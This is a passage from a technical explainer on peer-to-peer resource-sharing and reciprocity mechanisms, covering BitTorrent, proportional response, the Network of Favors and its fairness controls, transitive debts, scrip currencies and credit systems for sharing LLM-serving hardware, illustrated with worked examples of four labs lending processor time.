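Having peers update at different times mostly slowed convergence, but adding fading memory kept them about twelve times as far from equilibrium as the same mixture without it. Serving only the best-reciprocating neighbour did little harm over 400 rounds, which suggests a lender doesn't need to divide its capacity finely if it exchanges favours often enough.

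### Proportional response in a working system

When other peers use proportional response, a peer can do slightly better by departing from it. As B's case showed, an extra unit of capacity may bring back little from one partner and more from another, so the best reply is to move capacity to wherever it brings back the most. Working this out requires knowing the neighbours' total capacities and what everybody else has given them. Levin and colleagues gave one simulated peer this information. Its allocations differed from the proportional ones by about 30% on average, but its download speed improved by much less than 1%. Levin and colleagues call the rule strategy-proof in their abstract, meaning that no peer can gain by departing from it, but the simulation supports the weaker conclusion that a peer using a single identity gains almost nothing.

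Levin and colleagues also had to change the rule to make it work in practice. If peers consider only the previous round, they can end up taking turns indefinitely: A gives to B, then B repays A in the next round while A gives nothing. Their program, PropShare, uses a weighted average of the last four rounds. It also returns only 80% of its capacity in proportion to past contributions and uses the other 20% to try out new neighbours, slightly less than the 25% that a BitTorrent peer with four slots gives to a randomly chosen peer.

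In tests, PropShare was faster than standard BitTorrent on 20 of 21 live downloads. In a separate test with about 110 computers, PropShare users continued to finish quickly as their share of the network grew, while standard BitTorrent users took longer. So peers can adopt the rule one at a time. Zubeldía, Ferragut and Paganini look for ways to approximate proportional sharing when a peer can keep only a few connections open (*Neighbor selection for proportional fairness in P2P networks*).

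### Applying the rules to processor time

BitTorrent's rule and proportional response both count only recent help, which suits peers that need something from each other at the same time. Labs usually need help at different times. When everyone lends in the four-lab example, C has 60 processor-hours to lend at night, and A and D both want them. In the evening, the period just before, C received 30 from A and nothing from D, which was busy. If C counts only that period, A gets all 60, although D lent C 30 in the afternoon. B can't apply the formula at all, because it received nothing in the evening and would have to divide by zero.

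If C counts the whole previous day, it has received 60 from A and 30 from D, and gives them 40 and 20. The record should therefore cover at least one full cycle of busy and quiet periods. For labs whose peaks are months apart, that means keeping running totals, as in the Network of Favors.

Unlike bandwidth, processor time is also often lent in whole machines. Suppose A has ten idle machines and the proportional shares are 7.5 for B and 2.5 for C. A can lend seven to B and two to C, then alternate the tenth between them. If A has only one machine, it can run three of B's tasks for every one of C's. This works well when tasks take ten minutes, but if they take two days, C waits six days between turns.

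Serving the highest-ranked borrower first gives a similar result if the lender updates its ledger after every loan. Suppose A owes B 6 units of work and C 2, and lends ten machines one at a time for one unit each. The first four go to B, which brings both debts to 2. The next four go equally to B and C, which clears both debts. If nobody else is asking, A assigns the last two at random, so on average B gets 7 machines and C gets 3. Under BitTorrent's rule with two slots, each would get 5.

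| Rule | What a peer must remember | What strangers get | Main way to exploit it | Fit to processor time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest ranking first | Two totals per partner | Machines that no known creditor wants | Taking a first favour from every lender | Good for whole machines and for needs that alternate |
| Sen's probability | One balance per partner and its own average cost | Small favours often, large ones seldom | Collecting small favours from many helpers | Good where lending has a real cost, but needs a ranking to choose between borrowers |
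| BitTorrent's slots | Neighbours' recent upload speeds | A chance at the random slot | Giving just enough to win, or collecting random slots | Poor, because it takes no account of older favours |
| Proportional response | What each neighbour gave last round, or over several rounds | Nothing, unless the lender reserves a share | Posing as several peers | Good for short tasks if the record covers a full cycle |

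All four rules are safer if a peer relies on its own measurements. In simulations by Hellinga and colleagues, one of eight peers falsely reported that its ratio of value received to value given was zero, and it received everything the other seven had to give.

Newcomers also need less free capacity in a computing network than in BitTorrent, because a new lab can start by lending. When machines are scarce, a lender can therefore reserve much less than the quarter of capacity that BitTorrent sets aside for trying out new partners.

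## Deciding how much to offer when demand is low

When collaborators request less than they offer, ranking alone cannot keep the surplus from free-riders. Falcão and colleagues therefore have each owner decide how much to offer as well as whom to serve first.

Suppose demand falls in the four-lab network, so that A, B and C each need only 30 extra processor-hours in a busy period instead of 80. D still lends nothing and takes all it can. Over a day, the three lenders request 180 processor-hours and offer 360, so contention, which this section calculates from lenders' requests alone, is 0.5. The lenders get everything they request, so each has a satisfaction of 1, and D takes the other 180. But each lender's fairness ratio is only 0.5, because it lends 120 processor-hours and receives 60.

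Better ranking cannot raise that ratio. Collaborators take no more than they request, so if contention is κ and they lend everything, at most a fraction κ of it comes back to them. To reach a fairness ratio of τ, they must leave at least

1 − κ/τ

of their spare capacity unused. With κ = 0.5, that is 37.5% for a ratio of 0.8 and 47% for a ratio of 0.95.

### When the surplus matters

Owners of machines on a desktop grid may not mind if free-riders use the leftover hours, since the machines are running for their owners anyway. In the doctoral thesis *Conciliando Satisfação e Paridade para Promover Reciprocidade em Federações de Provedores*, which develops the 2015 proposal, Falcão (2018) considers dedicated servers in private clouds too expensive to give away without return. The thesis cites an estimate for a data centre with 50,000 servers, in which the servers cost $52.5 million a year,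 the power distribution and cooling infrastructure $18.4 million, and electricity $9.3 million. That is about $1,600 per server each year.

However, the owner spends most of this money whether or not they lend. Electricity accounts for about $186 of the $1,600, and the owner saves it only by switching the server off. If a borrower gains the full $1,600 worth of service, the lender's loss as a fraction of the borrower's gain, v, is about 0.12 before staff costs. The effect on behaviour is a stronger reason to withhold capacity. Owners may leave a federation in which others use their machines without lending in return, and free-riders have no reason to lend while they can get enough without doing so.

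### The 2015 control loop

Falcão and colleagues call the original protocol the Satisfaction-Driven Network of Favors, because lending everything gives collaborators the best chance of having their requests met. Their alternative, the Fairness-Driven Network of Favors, keeps the ranking and adds a feedback loop. Each collaborator chooses a target fairness ratio, τ, and repeats these steps:

1. It divides everything it has received from other peers by everything it has lent them.
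2. If the result is not above τ, it cuts its next offer by 5% of its total capacity, but never below zero.
3. If the result is above τ, it raises its next offer by 5%, up to its full capacity.
4. It lends whatever it has decided to offer in order of ranking, as before.

Suppose lab A adopts a target of 0.8 and adjusts its offer once a day. It can lend 120 processor-hours a day, so each change is 6 processor-hours. B and C keep lending everything, and A receives 60 processor-hours a day from them.

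| Day | A's offer | Received so far | Lent so far | Fairness ratio | Next offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 60 | 120 | 0.50 | 114 |
| 2 | 114 | 120 | 234 | 0.51 | 108 |
| 3 | 108 | 180 | 342 | 0.53 | 102 |
| 11 | 60 | 660 | 990 | 0.67 | 54 |
| 16 | 30 | 960 | 1,200 | 0.80 | 24 |
| 17 | 24 | 1,020 | 1,224 | 0.83 | 30 |
| 18 | 30 | 1,080 | 1,254 | 0.86 | 36 |

By day 11, A lends only as much as it receives each day. It keeps cutting its offer because the ratio covers its whole history, including the days when it lent too much. After day 17 it raises its offer again, reaches the full 120 on day 33, and drops below the target two days later. A peer that calculated the ratio from only recent weeks would react sooner, and its offer would swing less.

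The cuts also fall on the wrong labs. If A spreads them evenly over its two quiet periods, it offers 15 processor-hours on the afternoon of day 16 and 15 that evening. A is the only lender in the afternoon, when B and C need 60. In the evening B alone could serve C, so A could withhold all 60 of its processor-hours without harming a collaborator. A single figure for the whole offer doesn't distinguish between the two periods.

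### What the loop achieved in simulation

Falcão and colleagues tested the loop with 100 simulated peers. Of these, 75 were free-riders that asked for capacity in every step, and 25 were collaborators, each randomly either borrowing or lending. The collaborators' average fairness ratios after 4,000 steps are below, calculated from the reported percentage gains beside them.

| Contention | No control | Target 0.8 | Target 0.95 |
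|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.71 (+48%) | 0.77 (+60%) |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.83 (+3%) | 0.93 (+15%) |

At a contention of 0.5, the uncontrolled ratio of 0.48 was already close to the maximum of 0.5, so the ranking was working almost perfectly and the surplus caused nearly all the loss. At a contention of 1, free-riders used the chance surpluses that arise because supply equals demand only on average. At contentions of 2 and 4, the loop made little difference, as it should, because ranking already kept free-riders out.

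The gain at low contention is large enough to change whether lending is worthwhile. Collaborators as a group have a fairness ratio of 1 − ε, so raising that ratio from 0.48 to 0.77 lowers the free-rider share, ε, from about 0.52 to 0.23. By the earlier condition, ε < (1 − v)f, lending then beats free-riding whenever v is below 0.69, rather than only when v is below 0.31, as it is without control.

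Targets were harder to reach than these averages may suggest. When the target was 0.95 and contention was 0.5, only a few collaborators came close to the target, and their ratios varied more than with a target of 0.8. Falcão and colleagues reported only fairness, so the experiment does not show how many honest requests went unmet.

### A separate limit for each partner

In the later version, A sets a separate limit on what it will lend to each partner, starting at its full capacity. A then divides what it has received from each partner by what it has lent that partner, and compares this fairness ratio with a band, such as 0.75 to 0.95.

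- Below 0.75, A lowers the partner's limit by 5% of its capacity.
- Above 0.95, A raises the limit by the same amount, to build up credit with a partner that repays.
- Inside the band, A uses hill-climbing, a trial-and-error search for a higher ratio. If the ratio has risen since the last change, A makes the same change again. Otherwise it does the opposite.

For example, suppose A cuts B's limit from 60 processor-hours to 57 and the ratio rises from 0.80 to 0.82. A then cuts the limit to 54. If the ratio falls to 0.81, A goes back to 57.

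These ratios distinguish partners that have the same floored balance. In an example from Falcão, one partner has lent A 100 units and borrowed 102, while another has lent nothing and borrowed 300. Both have a floored balance of zero, but their ratios are 0.98 and 0. The first partner keeps a full or nearly full limit, while the second's limit falls to zero even when A has idle machines.

A has no ratio for a peer it has never lent to. Offering every stranger full capacity would reward D for returning under a new name each day, so A adjusts strangers' limits according to its overall fairness ratio. This reduces the loss, but if honest partners repay in full, an overall ratio of 0.75 still means that a quarter of what A lends goes to free-riders. With v at 0.1 and a quarter of peers free-riding, the population condition allows a free-rider share of only 0.225, so an owner would need a lower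 bound of about 0.78 to make lending the better policy.

In the four-lab example, separate limits prevent misplaced cuts, provided that borrowers first ask the peers that owe them. A then borrows 30 processor-hours from B at night and 30 from C in the morning, and lends each of them 30 in the afternoon. In the evening C borrows from B, which owes C for the morning. Every pair of lenders is even, so A keeps their limits unchanged and lowers only D's. If D keeps its name, A stops lending to it after 20 daily cuts, by which time D has taken 630 processor-hours from A. D would have taken 330 with cuts of 10%, and 3,030 with cuts of 1%.

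*Implementing fair sharing of resources with Fogbow middleware* (Monteiro, 2019) explains the hill-climbing rule in the same way, but the pseudocode in both theses doesn't quite implement it. It uses one variable for the direction of change, shared among all partners and reset at every run. To repeat or reverse the last change for B, A must store a direction for B and keep it between runs. Monteiro's pseudocode also treats a partner as a stranger unless its ratio is above zero. This would include a known free-rider, whose ratio is exactly zero. The program should instead check whether A has ever lent to the partner.

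### What fairness costs

The most visible drawback is idle hardware. Falcão simulated the later version with 200 peers, a quarter of them free-riders, over 5,000 steps. When contention would have been 0.5 without control, the limits raised it to 0.78. Collaborators requested the same amount in both cases, so they must have cut their lending by about 36%. Each withheld hour saves the lender a fraction v of what a free-rider would have gained, so the network as a whole loses unless withholding leads someone to start lending. The simulations cannot show whether it does, because their free-riders never changed their behaviour.

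Collaborators' own requests suffered surprisingly little. The average changes were as follows.

| Contention without control | Change in fairness | Change in satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +61.2% | −2% |
| 0.75 | +17.9% | −4% |
| 1 | +4.4% | −2.2% |

These averages come from networks of identical collaborators. When Falcão varied how often collaborators needed to borrow, the limits protected those that rarely borrowed, which would otherwise have lent far more than they got back. Frequent borrowers had lower fairness and satisfaction than they did without the limits, because the others were now offering less. An owner with heavy needs may therefore prefer a network where everyone lends everything.

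In a simulation, a request that nobody serves disappears at the end of the step, but in practice a user's job stays in the queue. Falcão therefore also ran 24-hour tests in Fogbow, software that links private clouds, with 40 collaborators, 10 free-riders and an intended contention of 0.5. When collaborators did not limit how much they offered, free-riders took so much that unmet requests piled up, and no collaborator's satisfaction exceeded 0.19. With limits, 85% of collaborators had a satisfaction between 0.90 and 0.95, while free-riders had at most 0.03. Limits that slightly reduce collaborators' satisfaction in a simulation can therefore greatly increase it when jobs queue.

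But about 4.5% of the collaborators in the Fogbow tests had less than half their requests met. They had received over 1.3 times as much as they had given, so their partners took them for free-riders. When demand is low, an honest peer may be unable to repay because nobody needs its machines. The timing probably made this worse. Peers switched between borrowing and lending every ten minutes, while lenders adjusted their limits by 5% every 30 seconds. A lender could cut a borrower's limit from full capacity to zero in ten minutes, just as the borrower was becoming able to repay. Falcão suggests that less frequent adjustments could give such peers more time, although free-riders would benefit too. A limit should take several cycles of busy and quiet periods to reach zero.

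### When everyone cuts at once

A single peer can stop lending for a while and recover, because others keep serving it and its ratio rises. But if all peers stop, nobody receives anything, so no ratio changes, every limit stays at zero, and each owner waits for somebody else to lend first.

In Falcão's simulations of identical collaborators, this happened whenever contention started at 0.25, even when only a quarter of peers were free-riders. At a contention of 0.5, it happened in a third of the scenarios where three-quarters were free-riders. Cutting by only 0.1% of capacity at a time kept these networks running, but the results were poor. For example, at a contention of 0.25, collaborators got back between 27% and 52% of what they lent.

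Demanding more fairness also made collapse more likely. At a contention of 0.5 with a quarter of peers free-riding, most of the networks collapsed with a lower bound of 0.85, and all of them collapsed with 0.95. Changing the upper bound from 0.95 to 1 made almost no difference. Falcão recommends a band of 0.75 to 0.95 and steps of 5% as a cautious setting. As a possible safeguard, each peer could always offer a small fixed amount, divided by ranking among all peers that have fallen below the band. Free-riders would get some of it, but collaborators could use the rest to begin repaying one another.

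Separate limits can cause a collapse even without free-riders. Falcão simulated three groups that took turns borrowing, standing idle and lending. Each group always lent to one of the other two and borrowed from the third. Overall, members could get back as much as they gave, but never from the peers they had helped, so every partner looked like a free-rider and exchange stopped between steps 37 and 43. To prevent this, Falcão and colleagues have a peer that is about to leave a machine idle first look for a chain of debts through which a third party can repay the favour.

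## Repaying favours through third parties and transferable credits

The smallest chain of debts that direct reciprocity cannot settle has three peers. Falcão and colleagues describe a federation in which A has plenty of processing power but too little storage, B has storage but needs bandwidth, and C has bandwidth but needs processing power. A serves C, C serves B and B serves A. Suppose each favour is worth 10 units and all three take place in every round. Each peer gets everything it requests and gives the same amount, so its satisfaction and fairness ratio are both 1, even though the balances in the three ledgers keep growing.

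| Ledger | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| A's | B +10, C −10 | B +20, C −20 |
| B's | C +10, A −10 | C +20, A −20 |
| C's | A +10, B −10 | A +20, B −20 |

A positive balance means the ledger's owner owes that partner. A owes B more every round and can never repay the debt, because B has no use for processing power. C takes from A every round and gives nothing back, just as a free-rider would.

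Under the basic Network of Favors, the cycle can continue as long as A has processors to spare. But C's ranking in A's ledger stays at zero, so if a free-rider asks for the same processors, C has only an even chance of getting them. If A also sets a separate limit for each partner, it cuts C's limit until C gets nothing. Such cuts stopped all exchange in Falcão's simulation of three groups.

### Mismatched resources and mismatched timing

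In the example, the peers' resources don't match, but timing can produce the same cycle among peers with identical machines. Suppose A, B and C all lend processors, and each has one period a day when it borrows, one when it lends and one when its own work exactly fills its machines.

| Period | Lends | Borrows | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | A | C | B |
| Afternoon | C | B | A |
| Evening | B | A | C |

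A again serves C, C serves B and B serves A. The four labs avoid this problem because every pair can trade in both directions.

When resources don't match, all three favours can happen at once, so the peers can trade in a ring without anyone extending credit. Falcão and colleagues cite file-sharing systems that organise such rings and make every member contribute before it consumes. When timing doesn't match, only one favour is possible at a time. A has to lend in the morning and wait until evening to be repaid, so somebody must record the debt until then.

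### Transitive reciprocity

With transitive reciprocity, a peer that cannot repay a favour itself asks one of its own debtors to do so. In the timing example, A lends C 10 units in the morning and C lends B 10 in the afternoon. If A needs help in the evening and C cannot provide it, C asks B to help A instead.

1. A sends its request to C, which owes it 10.
2. C has nothing to spare, so it asks B, which owes C 10, to serve A instead.
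3. B does the work for A and tells A that it is acting for C.
4. A records 10 units received from C and nothing from B. B records 10 given to C and nothing to A. C records 10 received from B and 10 given to A.

The table below shows one side of each pair; the partner's ledger has the same figure with the opposite sign.

| Time | C in A's ledger | B in C's ledger | A in B's ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
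| After the morning | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| After the afternoon | −10 | −10 | 0 |
| After the evening, if B's favour counts as B's own | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| After the evening, with transitive reciprocity | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Falcão and colleagues count five messages for an exchange among three peers, compared with six for Scrivener and ten for CompactPSH, two earlier protocols. They also cap the size of the favour. If B would lend C up to 30 units and C would lend A up to 20, B gives A at most 20 on C's behalf.

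They argue that the method keeps direct reciprocity's protection against false reports. This is true for A and B, which both saw the work take place, but not for C, which did not. If B reports that it served A and A denies it, C cannot tell whether to cancel B's debt or its own debt to A. C could require a receipt signed by A, but A might refuse to sign. The risk is small in a federation whose members know one another, and C can limit it by forwarding only small requests until it has reason to trust both A and B.

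### How much more peers lend

Falcão and colleagues simulated a federation of 60 organisations with ten users each, over 72 hours of demand modelled on records from real computing grids. All peers set separate limits for each partner. A peer that needed resources first asked those that owed it favours, then looked for chains of debt, starting with the shortest, and then asked strangers. The researchers compared the total resources lent with and without transitive reciprocity.

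| Peers tried at each link in the chain | Longest chain allowed | Average increase in lending |
|---|---|---|
| All | 4 peers | 12.83% |
| All | 5 peers | 26.38% |
| One in three | 4 peers | 6.02% |
| One in three | 5 peers | 7.53% |

The first two rows are for the larger of the two peer capacities that Falcão and colleagues tested. Trying every peer is unrealistic because, in a network of 60, chains of up to five peers give nearly 200,000 combinations for a single provider. If each peer tries one in three of the others, the search takes up to 420 messages for chains of four. By the same calculation, chains of five take up to 8,420 messages, twenty times as many, and increase lending by another 1.5 percentage points. Falcão and colleagues recommend chains of four.

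Chains of only three peers reduced lending in 2.8% of the runs that tried every peer, and in some of those that tried fewer. An extra favour early on changes balances and limits, which can block a larger favour later. The earlier simulations had found only gains, but they used much simpler patterns of demand. Total lending doesn't show whether the extra capacity went to the peers that were owed it, so an operator should check satisfaction and fairness ratios for each peer before adopting the method.

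### Borrowing on a third party's word

Transitive reciprocity needs a chain of existing debts, and these chains are rare when the same peers seldom meet twice. In *One hop Reputations for Peer to Peer File Sharing Workloads*, Piatek, Isdal and colleagues (2008) observed 14 million BitTorrent users for a month. At least 91.5% of pairs that met in one download never met in another. If the chance of meeting again is at most 8.5%, the condition w > c/b requires a favour to help the receiver about 12 times as much as it burdens the giver. But 97% of users were linked to one another, either directly or through one of the 2,000 most popular users.

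Piatek and colleagues use those popular users as intermediaries. When A and B meet for the first time, they exchange lists of up to 2,000 possible intermediaries and look for names in common. For each shared intermediary I, B supplies a statement of its record with I, signed by I. A then calculates

B's value through I = (received by A from I / given by A to I) × (received by I from B / given by I to B).

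The totals include transfers that the intermediary I has vouched for as well as I's own transfers. Suppose A has received 60 megabytes from I and given it 50, while I has received 30 from B and given it 20. B's value through I is (60/50) × (30/20) = 1.8. If a second intermediary gives a value of 0.8, the average is 1.3. Under the default policy, A serves anyone above 0.9, so B gets the data. A then reports the transfer to the intermediaries, which raises A's standing with them and lowers B's.

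Standing with an intermediary can run short, because users create it only by serving the intermediary directly. Later transfers just move it between users. The 2,000 most popular users accounted for 1.6% of all demand, so serving them could create enough standing for only a small part of everyone else's trade. Piatek and colleagues therefore count each byte that an intermediary receives directly as 100, which is above the minimum of about 63 (1/0.016). The multiplier also rewards intermediaries for their work, because other users compete to serve them. Each popular intermediary would have to handle about 3 megabytes of updates a day.

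In a test with 100 computers downloading a 25-megabyte file, the median download time fell from 972 to 766 seconds because the computers recorded which partners were fast and sent data to those first. The test did not show whether the scheme achieved its purpose of getting users to contribute more by having intermediaries record their contributions.

### Moving a debt before using it

*A Sybilproof Indirect Reciprocity Mechanism for Peer-to-Peer Networks* (Landa, Griffin and colleagues, 2009) describes PledgeRoute, a system for transferring debts between peers. A peer finds a chain of debts leading to the peer whose help it wants, reduces every debt in the chain by the same amount, and creates a new debt between the two peers at the ends.

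Suppose C owes A 30 units and B owes C 12. A wants help from B, so it exchanges 12 units of its credit with C for credit with B. C now owes A 18, B owes C nothing, and B owes A 12. A's total credit is still 30, and C's net position is unchanged because its debt and its credit both fell by 12. The smallest debt in the chain sets the maximum transfer. Landa and colleagues relate this rule to maximum flow, which also underlies some reputation systems built to resist false identities.

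A can make the transfer today and call on B next week, even if C is offline by then. Under transitive reciprocity, C has to be available to forward the request when A needs help. PledgeRoute therefore works better when peers are available at different times, but they must regularly send announcements through the network in advance so that others can discover who owes whom. In simulations with 1,000 peers and an average of 150 neighbours each, ten announcements per peer uncovered about 55% of the credit that peers could have transferred with full information.

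Each transfer also uses up debts that later transfers might need. In the example, two debts lose 12 units each and one new debt of 12 replaces them. To create more debts, peers can form a ring in which each promises some help to the next and receives a promise of the same amount from the one before. Nobody's net position changes, but later transfers can use the new debts.

A member of the ring may not keep its promise, so Landa and colleagues have each peer limit its exposure to a partner, starting at a small amount τ. The limit rises from nτ to (n + 1)τ only after the partner repays another nτ. A limit of 4τ thus requires total repayments of τ + 2τ + 3τ = 6τ, and a limit of 10τ requires 45τ. A cheat must therefore do several times as much honest work before it can default on a large promise.

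In simulations, peers that could transfer debts got priority service far more often than peers limited to direct reciprocity, and free-riders did worse than both. But the simulated peers had unlimited capacity, so they never had to choose between borrowers. The advantage might be smaller with limited capacity, because a debt is worth less when many creditors ask the same debtor for service at once.

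### What transferable credits add

Peers don't need to look for chains if they all accept the same credit. Suppose A, B and C in the timing example each start with 10 credits. C pays A in the morning, B pays C in the afternoon and A pays B in the evening. Each then has 10 credits again, and none of them needs to know that they form a cycle.

Transferable credits require a record that all members of the network trust. When A offers B a credit, B has to know that the credit is genuine and that A has not already spent it. B cannot check this in its own private ledger, because A may have earned and spent its credits with peers that B has never met.

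Credits can also leave a peer waiting while suitable machines are idle. Once it has run out of credits, it is refused those machines until another peer wants its services, whereas under the Network of Favors it would have received them.

Credits are still a way to repay favours indirectly if each credit always stands for the same amount of work and peers can get one only by lending. The system becomes a market when lenders compete on price, or when someone who has never lent anything can buy credits with money.

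### How KARMA keeps accounts without a centre

*KARMA* (Vishnumurthy, Chandrakumar and Sirer, 2003) describes a credit system in which peers act as banks. A group of peers called a bank-set holds each account, and every member stores a copy of the balance. A peer cannot choose its bank-set, because the assignment depends on a random-looking identifier that the peer gets by solving a computational puzzle.

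1. A signs an order to pay B and sends it to A's bank-set. The order has a serial number so that nobody can use it twice.
2. Members of A's bank-set deduct the amount and notify B's bank-set, whose members ask them to confirm. B's bank-set accepts the payment if a majority confirms.
3. B's bank-set adds the amount to B's account and informs B, which then delivers the file or result.

If B takes the payment and delivers nothing, A complains to its bank-set, and B must produce a receipt signed by A or lose the money. The delivery is encrypted so that A gets the key only if B gets the receipt. Like other receipts, this one does not show that a computed answer is right.

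The system is safe as long as honest peers hold a majority in each bank-set. Vishnumurthy and colleagues calculate that in a network of a million peers, with 64 in each bank-set, an attacker who controlled a tenth of the peers would have less than a six-in-a-million chance of holding a majority in any bank-set. They also suggest paying bank-set members a small fee from each transaction, because a peer could avoid the work of running accounts.

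The average balance changes as members come and go. If peers spend all their credits and leave, those who remain hold more each. At the end of each period of several months, KARMA therefore multiplies every balance by

ρ = (old total × new number of peers)/(new total × old number of peers).

Suppose 1,000 peers hold 10,000 credits, and 200 of them spend everything and leave. The average balance rises from 10 to 12.5. The correction factor is (10,000 × 800)/(10,000 × 1,000) = 0.8, so a balance of 50 becomes 40 and the average returns to 10. Each correction requires every peer to report to every other, which takes about a million messages in a network of 1,000 peers and a hundred million in one of 10,000. This traffic is tolerable a few times a year but rules out quick corrections.

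KARMA's members still have to earn what they spend, apart from a starting allowance, but a buyer holds an auction for each piece of a file and chooses among the sellers' bids. This makes KARMA a market with its own currency, though outsiders cannot buy into it with money.

### How much credit is too much

KARMA keeps the average balance constant but leaves the designer to choose it. In *Optimizing Scrip Systems*, Kash, Friedman and Halpern (2007) studied this choice for scrip, a currency valid only within one system. Their paper draws on the story of a babysitting co-op whose members paid one another in coupons. The co-op first had too few coupons to keep exchanges going, so it gave every couple more. Eventually couples had so many that nobody wanted to babysit to earn another, and those who wanted to go out could not find a sitter.

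In the model, each peer picks a threshold k and offers to work only while it holds fewer than k credits. Suppose all peers are alike, use a threshold of 4 and pay one credit per favour. If requests and jobs fall on peers at random, credit holdings in a large network settle into the following pattern.

| Average credits per peer | Peers with none, who cannot borrow | Peers with 4, who will not work |
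|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 5% |
| 2 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 5% | 46% |
| 4 | 0% | 100% |

When peers hold an average of 1 credit each, almost half of requests fail because the borrower cannot pay. With an average of 3, only a twentieth fail for that reason, and although almost half the peers refuse work, the rest can serve everyone if their machines are free. With an average of 4, no peer will work, even though all of them can pay.

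Peers also lower their thresholds as credits become easier to earn, so the collapse comes before the average reaches the original threshold. Halpern's *Robustness and Optimization of Scrip Systems* summarises the main result, that total welfare rises with the money supply up to a "monetary crash", at which a credit is worth too little for anyone to work for it. The crash depends on fixed prices. If lenders could charge two credits instead of one, extra money would raise prices rather than stop work.

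The best amount of money is therefore just below the point at which the system fails, which is hard to hit with rough estimates. *An Equilibrium Analysis of Scrip Systems* (2012) gives a simple algorithm for finding the thresholds that peers will settle on, but the designer must still know how much peers value help and how much they dislike working. Because too little money blocks only some exchanges while too much blocks them all, it is safer in practice to start well below the estimated crash point and add credits while watching how many requests find no willing lender. Private BitTorrent communities can instead suffer from a shortage of credit.

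The right amount also depends on who takes part. Hoarders take credits out of circulation by earning them and never spending them. Halpern notes that hoarders usually lower welfare but make a crash less likely, and that a designer can offset them by issuing more credits. *Optimizing Scrip Systems* (2012), a second paper by the three researchers, recommends issuing fewer credits where there are altruists, who work without needing them. It also finds that collusion tends to help the network as a whole, while false identities generally harm it.

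### WWW.Serve

Several recent systems use credits to share the hardware that runs large language models. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026) designed WWW.Serve for server owners whose own users' demand peaks at different times. An owner can run a request locally or pay a credit to pass it to another server. Owners decide for themselves when to accept outside work, which model to run and how much of their credit to stake as a deposit they could lose.

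When a server passes on a request, the network picks another at random, with probability proportional to the credits each server has staked. If the chosen server declines, the search continues. A server with 30 of the 100 staked credits gets about 30% of the offers. A server with no stake gets none, so a newcomer needs some credits before it can earn more.

Every server keeps a copy of a blockchain, a ledger in which each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the previous one. The server that records a payment sends the new entry to the others, and the payment becomes final once a majority has checked and accepted it.

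To discourage owners from running poor models, WWW.Serve sends a small fraction of requests to two servers and has other servers judge which answer is better. The winner and the judges earn extra credits, and the loser forfeits part of its stake. Let R be the payment for a request, c the cost of running it, p the chance of such a contest, and Q the chance of winning one. A server's expected gain per request is

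R − c + p(Q × bonus − (1 − Q) × penalty).

Wang and colleagues set Q = (1 + q − q̄)/2, where q is a server's chance of giving a high-quality answer and q̄ is the network's stake-weighted average. They prove that stakes shift towards whichever group of servers earns more per request, and conclude that good servers gradually take over.

This conclusion holds only if good servers do earn more. By the formula, a better server comes out ahead of a worse one if its extra running cost is less than

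p × (difference in q) × (bonus + penalty)/2.

Suppose a tenth of requests lead to contests, the bonus and the penalty each equal one payment, and the two servers have q values of 0.9 and 0.3. The limit is then 0.06 of a payment. If the small model is cheaper to run by 0.1 of a payment, its owner earns more than the good model's owner despite losing most contests. An operator can prevent this by holding more contests or raising the stakes, but more contests use more capacity. If servers pass on 500 of 1,000 requests and a tenth of those lead to contests with two judges each, the network must process 150 extra requests.

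In tests, better models accumulated credits faster. Servers running versions of one model with 8 billion, 4 billion and 0.6 billion parameters won 57%, 53% and 39% of their contests. With the same model on different hardware, the fastest type of server handled 1,717 requests and the slowest 1,088, so faster servers also earned more. But the tests did not subtract electricity or hardware costs from these earnings, so they don't show whether an owner is better off with the larger model.

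Wang and colleagues also compared WWW.Serve with servers working alone and with a central scheduler. The average time to complete a request, in seconds, was as follows.

| Test | Servers | Working alone | Central scheduler | WWW.Serve | Reduction compared with working alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 200 | 188 | 184 | 8% |
| 2 | 4 | 227 | 168 | 168 | 26% |
| 3 | 4 | 238 | 206 | 198 | 17% |
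| 4 | 8 | 241 | 170 | 175 | 27.6% |

The share of requests completed within a target time was up to 1.5 times as high as when servers worked alone. Most of this gain probably comes from demand peaking at different times on different servers, as with the four labs. In the first test, one server was busiest in the first five minutes and another in the last five.

The tests are weaker evidence of whether owners would cooperate, because the researchers set every server to pass on and accept requests 80% of the time and each test covered only 12.5 minutes of requests. They also used a single shared ledger instead of the blockchain, so the times don't include any delay from waiting for a majority to confirm payments.

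WWW.Serve is close to favour exchange as long as owners can get credits only by serving others, although they compete on quality and stake. But Wang and colleagues intend it as "an open, competitive market" and suggest tying credits to real currency. An owner could then serve others purely for income, and anyone with money, even a company with no servers, could buy all the capacity they wanted without having helped others.

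### PlanetServe and SwarmHarness

*PlanetServe* (Fang, Hua and colleagues, 2025) proposes a simpler exchange for organisations that want to run their own models on a larger scale for short periods. An organisation that contributes 5 servers for 30 days may use 30 similar servers for 5 days, since both come to 150 server-days. It must also keep its reputation above a threshold. A committee of known institutions, such as university research groups, tests the servers with disguised requests and records credits and reputations.

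This is still reciprocity, although an organisation draws on a common pool instead of on the partners it has helped. The committee values servers by what they would cost to rent from a public cloud, so there is no bidding. The system would become a market if organisations could sell unused credits. Its weakness is that it depends on the committee, and Wang and colleagues criticise GenTorrent, an earlier system by the same team, for relying on trusted organisations in this way. Four departments that already trust a university computing office might see this dependence as an advantage. Fang and colleagues tested 16 model servers and found that sending requests to servers with reusable earlier work could cut delays by more than half, but they did not test whether the credits encourage organisations to contribute.

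In *SwarmHarness* (Jose, 2026), each peer keeps its own credit balance, with no committee or blockchain, and borrowers sign the credits they award to lenders. When several peers work on one task, they split the credits by Shapley value, which averages what each peer adds over every order in which they could have joined. Suppose A alone would achieve a quality of 0.6, B alone 0.2, and the two together 1.0. A adds 0.6 if it joins first and 0.8 if it joins second, so its share is 0.7 and B's is 0.3. A newcomer's starting credits stay locked until the borrower confirms that it has completed a task.

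Signed awards can prove what a peer has earned, but without a shared record, other peers can't easily tell what it has already spent. Jose describes credits mainly as a guide to who gets priority, but also allows peers to buy them from one another by private agreement, so a peer no longer has to lend in order to borrow. The design leaves open how to price credits and prevent inflation, and it has not yet been tested in experiments.

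### Paying only what favours cannot settle

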